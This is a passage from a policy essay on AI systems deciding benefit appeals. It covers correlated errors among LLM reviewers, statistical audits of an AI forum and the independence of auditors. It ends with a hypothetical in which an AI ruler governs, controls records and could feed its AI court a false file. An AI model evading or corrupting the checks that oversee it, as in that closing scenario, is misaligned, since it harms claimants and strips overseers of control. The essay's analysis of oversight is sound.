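- In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers rejected 35 per cent of the correct ones and did not significantly improve accuracy. A reviewer from another model family did. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review.
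- Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by one model. Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions found 42.7 per cent of them, while one review by it and one by another developer's model found 56.7 per cent. But this mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from the outsider's skill.
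- In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model, from different families, were both wrong about 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115. They overlapped more than two Qwen models of different sizes did.

An agency therefore cannot rely on the supplier's name and would have to test the reviewer on cases with known mistakes.

Some of the overlap may not be error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models and found that some of their agreement on "wrong" answers came from a flaw in the test. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of model built for making decisions, but it could not rule out that disagreement among the human raters explained part of the overlap. Any test that treats a court's answer as the right one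 could have the same problem.

Human reviewers share mistakes too, though perhaps less often than AI models do. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three LLMs had an average correlation of 0.77, while the figure for human forecasters is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, and tribunal members who trained in the same law and follow the same guidance probably have more in common than a crowd of forecasters. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), the errors of six models overlapped more on events after their training data ended (0.62) than on earlier ones (0.42). Events that surprise everyone raise such figures, but the result is still a concern for appeals because no model has seen Ana's case before.

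### Checking a sample instead of every case

Humans who cannot hear every appeal could check the forum's work as a whole. Caputo wants American courts to reward agencies that do this, under a standard he calls "deference to audit". Judges would ask whether the agency had tested the AI system properly, rather than assess the system's reasoning themselves or simply trust the agency's expertise. The agency would have to keep a "Model and System Dossier" on the system's role, its data, its error rates for different groups, its stress tests and the officials responsible for it, and get independent verification that it had met the standards. The court would then presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable, though a claimant could still win by showing a specific flaw that the tests had missed.

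To see what such an audit could find, suppose that the AI forum decides 50,000 appeals a year. Humans rehear 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and find 40 wrong. The estimated error rate is 4 per cent, but another random sample would have given a slightly different figure. The usual 95 per cent interval is

0.04 ± 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000),

or 2.8 to 5.2 per cent. The forum has therefore probably decided between 1,400 and 2,600 appeals wrongly. At three hours each, the rehearings take 3,000 hours, while hearing every appeal would take 150,000.

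The audit identifies only 40 of the people whose appeals the forum decided wrongly. If Ana's appeal was not in the sample, 96 per cent accuracy does not help her pay her rent. The auditors may find more of these people if the mistakes have a pattern. For example, if the forum had given too little weight to text messages in 30 of the 40 cases, the agency could search all 50,000 appeals for text messages and rehear the ones that contain them. If the mistakes have nothing in common, more than 1,300 people will keep a wrong ruling, and no one will know who they are.

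The estimate also depends on the rehearings being right. If the human auditors wrongly disagreed with just 2 per cent of the sound rulings, about 19 of the 40 "errors" would be the auditors' own mistakes. Two people could rehear each case separately to reduce this problem. Error rates for small groups are harder to estimate. If 500 of the 50,000 appellants needed an interpreter, only about ten would be in the sample. If the auditors found no mistakes in those ten cases, the true error rate for the group could still be as high as 26 per cent.

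An agency could save the 3,000 hours by having a second AI system do the rehearings, but the audit would miss the mistakes that both systems make. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, a second model rechecked 40 items and agreed on all 40. The paper cautions that agreement between models is not verification, and that even 40 out of 40 leaves room for disagreement on about 7 per cent of items. In the appeals example, an AI auditor that missed 60 per cent of the forum's mistakes would find 16 instead of 40, and the agency would report an error rate of 1.6 per cent.

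The auditors also need independence. Caputo warns that an agency's internal auditors may share the blind spots of the team they check, and would add outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. For the most important systems he also suggests central review, possibly in the White House budget office. Review there would be under the president's control. Caputo describes how the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. A president who wanted fewer appeals to succeed could replace an auditor who complained that the forum rejected too many.

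Abiri argues that a person who loses needs an easy way to challenge an AI-backed decision, an impartial reconsideration by a published deadline, and a remedy that corrects the result. He adds that silence should not count as refusal, and that a public register should show how appeals have changed outcomes and rules. He does not say that a human must do the reconsidering, though his examples of outside reviewers are an ombudsman, a tribunal and a regulator. An audit does not give the person who lost any of these protections, but an agency also needs audits that include uncontested refusals, because reconsideration does not help people who never complain.

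### Who reviews the reviewer?

The auditors can be wrong too, and so can anyone who audits them. Human courts have the same problem, since appeals end at a supreme court whose judges are also fallible. This is tolerable because people outside the courts have some power over them. Parliament can change a rule that the judges have misread, and voters can replace parliament. An AI-run forum could be subject to similar checks if human auditors sampled its rulings, a court could suspend it and parliament could rewrite its instructions.

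The Irish legal philosopher John Danaher doubts that people at the top of such a structure would really be in control. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, he uses *algocracy* to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. An algocracy can still have humans who approve or override every decision, but if they can't understand what a recommendation is based on, they may be unable to question it.

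Danaher adapts David Estlund's warning about rule by experts. If good results help to make a decision legitimate, and some group is better than everyone else at reaching them, legitimacy seems to require giving that group power. The same reasoning favours algorithms if they get better results. But Danaher thinks legitimacy also depends on procedure, including whether people can take part and understand what is happening. Otherwise a government could justify cruelty to witnesses whenever it produced more accurate verdicts. He ends pessimistically, because resisting algorithms would give up their benefits and he sees no satisfactory way to accommodate them while keeping human control.

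The worry is strongest where algorithms find patterns that no person could find, as in the data-mining systems Danaher has in mind. Appeals are different because people can do the task themselves. An auditor can rehear Ana's case without knowing how the model works. The auditor can read the form and the text message, question the manager, and then compare their own decision with the forum's. This advantage disappears if the forum uses patterns in a million other claims to decide that Ana is lying. A rule limiting the forum to evidence that a human could weigh would therefore protect Ana and keep this kind of audit possible.

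*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies to Danaher that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of what decision-makers owe the public. Algorithms do not seem to have such obligations, so the paper doubts that standards made for human government apply to them. This may mean that an algorithm does no wrong, but it gives nobody a reason to obey it. People who set up and oversee an AI-run forum still have these obligations.

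The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that power over others is in tension with freedom, equality and collective self-government even when it does good. He says those who govern must use proper procedures and have the authority to govern. They must also meet a *publicity requirement*, which means that reasonably competent members of the community can work out whether the first two conditions hold. People can't do this unless those in power explain their decisions, so the duty to explain is owed to the whole community as well as to the person who lost.

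According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), this means the public should be able to see the rules AI systems apply, and also whether the training data were appropriate, whether the process is robust, and whether the system reaches the right decisions for the right reasons. A published audit could supply much of this, but a letter telling Ana why she lost could not, since it would not show whether the forum treats other people properly. Lazar thinks an individual right to an explanation complements the public one, so on his account Ana should have both.

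### AI at every level

Suppose an AI system governs. It sets the benefit rules and runs the agency, while other AI systems hear appeals, audit the results and review the auditors. Nobody outside this structure can change it.

Extra levels of review add little if all the systems make similar mistakes. Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent judges a group of AI judges is equivalent to, using the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. When *ρ* is 0.56, three judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, ten are equivalent to 1.7, and no number is equivalent to more than 1.8. The formula describes how much evidence a vote contains and doesn't predict how many appeals a hierarchy would get right, but it suggests that a tenth level of review would add almost nothing.

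Kim and colleagues simulated something similar in hiring. Each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen LLM to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the employers had chosen at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so error doesn't explain the whole gap. But an applicant whom one model ranked too low could not count on another to rank them higher.

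Such a system's best hope is a set of lasting rules that the ruler did not write. The AI company Anthropic steers its models with written principles, a method it calls constitutional AI. Abiri proposes *public constitutional AI*, in which a political community writes the principles, publishes its reasons, and can amend them through public procedures. The constitution would also specify who may depart from the principles and how they must justify it. People might adopt such a constitution before the AI system takes power and have a separate AI court apply it.

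There is a reasonable case that this court could constrain the ruler. It has no career, family or pension for the ruler to threaten. If the model is public and nobody can alter it secretly, anyone can give a copy the same file and see how it rules. If the official AI court kept ruling for the government while copies elsewhere ruled against it, the tampering would be obvious. When a government packs a human court, lawyers can argue for years about whether the new judges are sincere. The AI court might even meet Lazar's publicity requirement more easily than human judges, whose private thinking nobody can rerun.

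The first argument against is that an AI-run court would depend on the ruler to enforce its decisions, because in this system the ruler controls the payments, the police and the computers that run the court. Human courts also depend on other people to carry out their judgments, but officials can refuse a president's order to ignore one, while software the ruler controls would obey. The ruler also keeps the records, so it could give the court a false file, and every copy of the AI would reach the same wrong answer.

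Lasting rules are also difficult because the court has to apply them to situations nobody foresaw. Caputo's example is a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic, which may handle long COVID claims badly. If nobody may update the court's model, its rulings will gradually fit the world less well, but any person or system allowed to update it can change what the constitution means in practice without amending the text. A human supreme court faces the same choice, but legislators and voters can respond to its decision. If the court and the ruler learned from similar data, they may also misread a clause in the same way without either noticing.

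The case against is stronger, because public copies of the court constrain a ruler only if people who see the tampering can do something about it. Otherwise, the court binds only a ruler that is already willing to obey. A system like this might still treat Ana well, since an AI government has no reason to care about one claim for 1,200 euros, and the court might decide thousands of such claims correctly. Papagianneas saw a similar line between ordinary and sensitive cases in China's court platforms. An honest record in benefit appeals would therefore be weak evidence of how the court would rule on whether the government must give up power.
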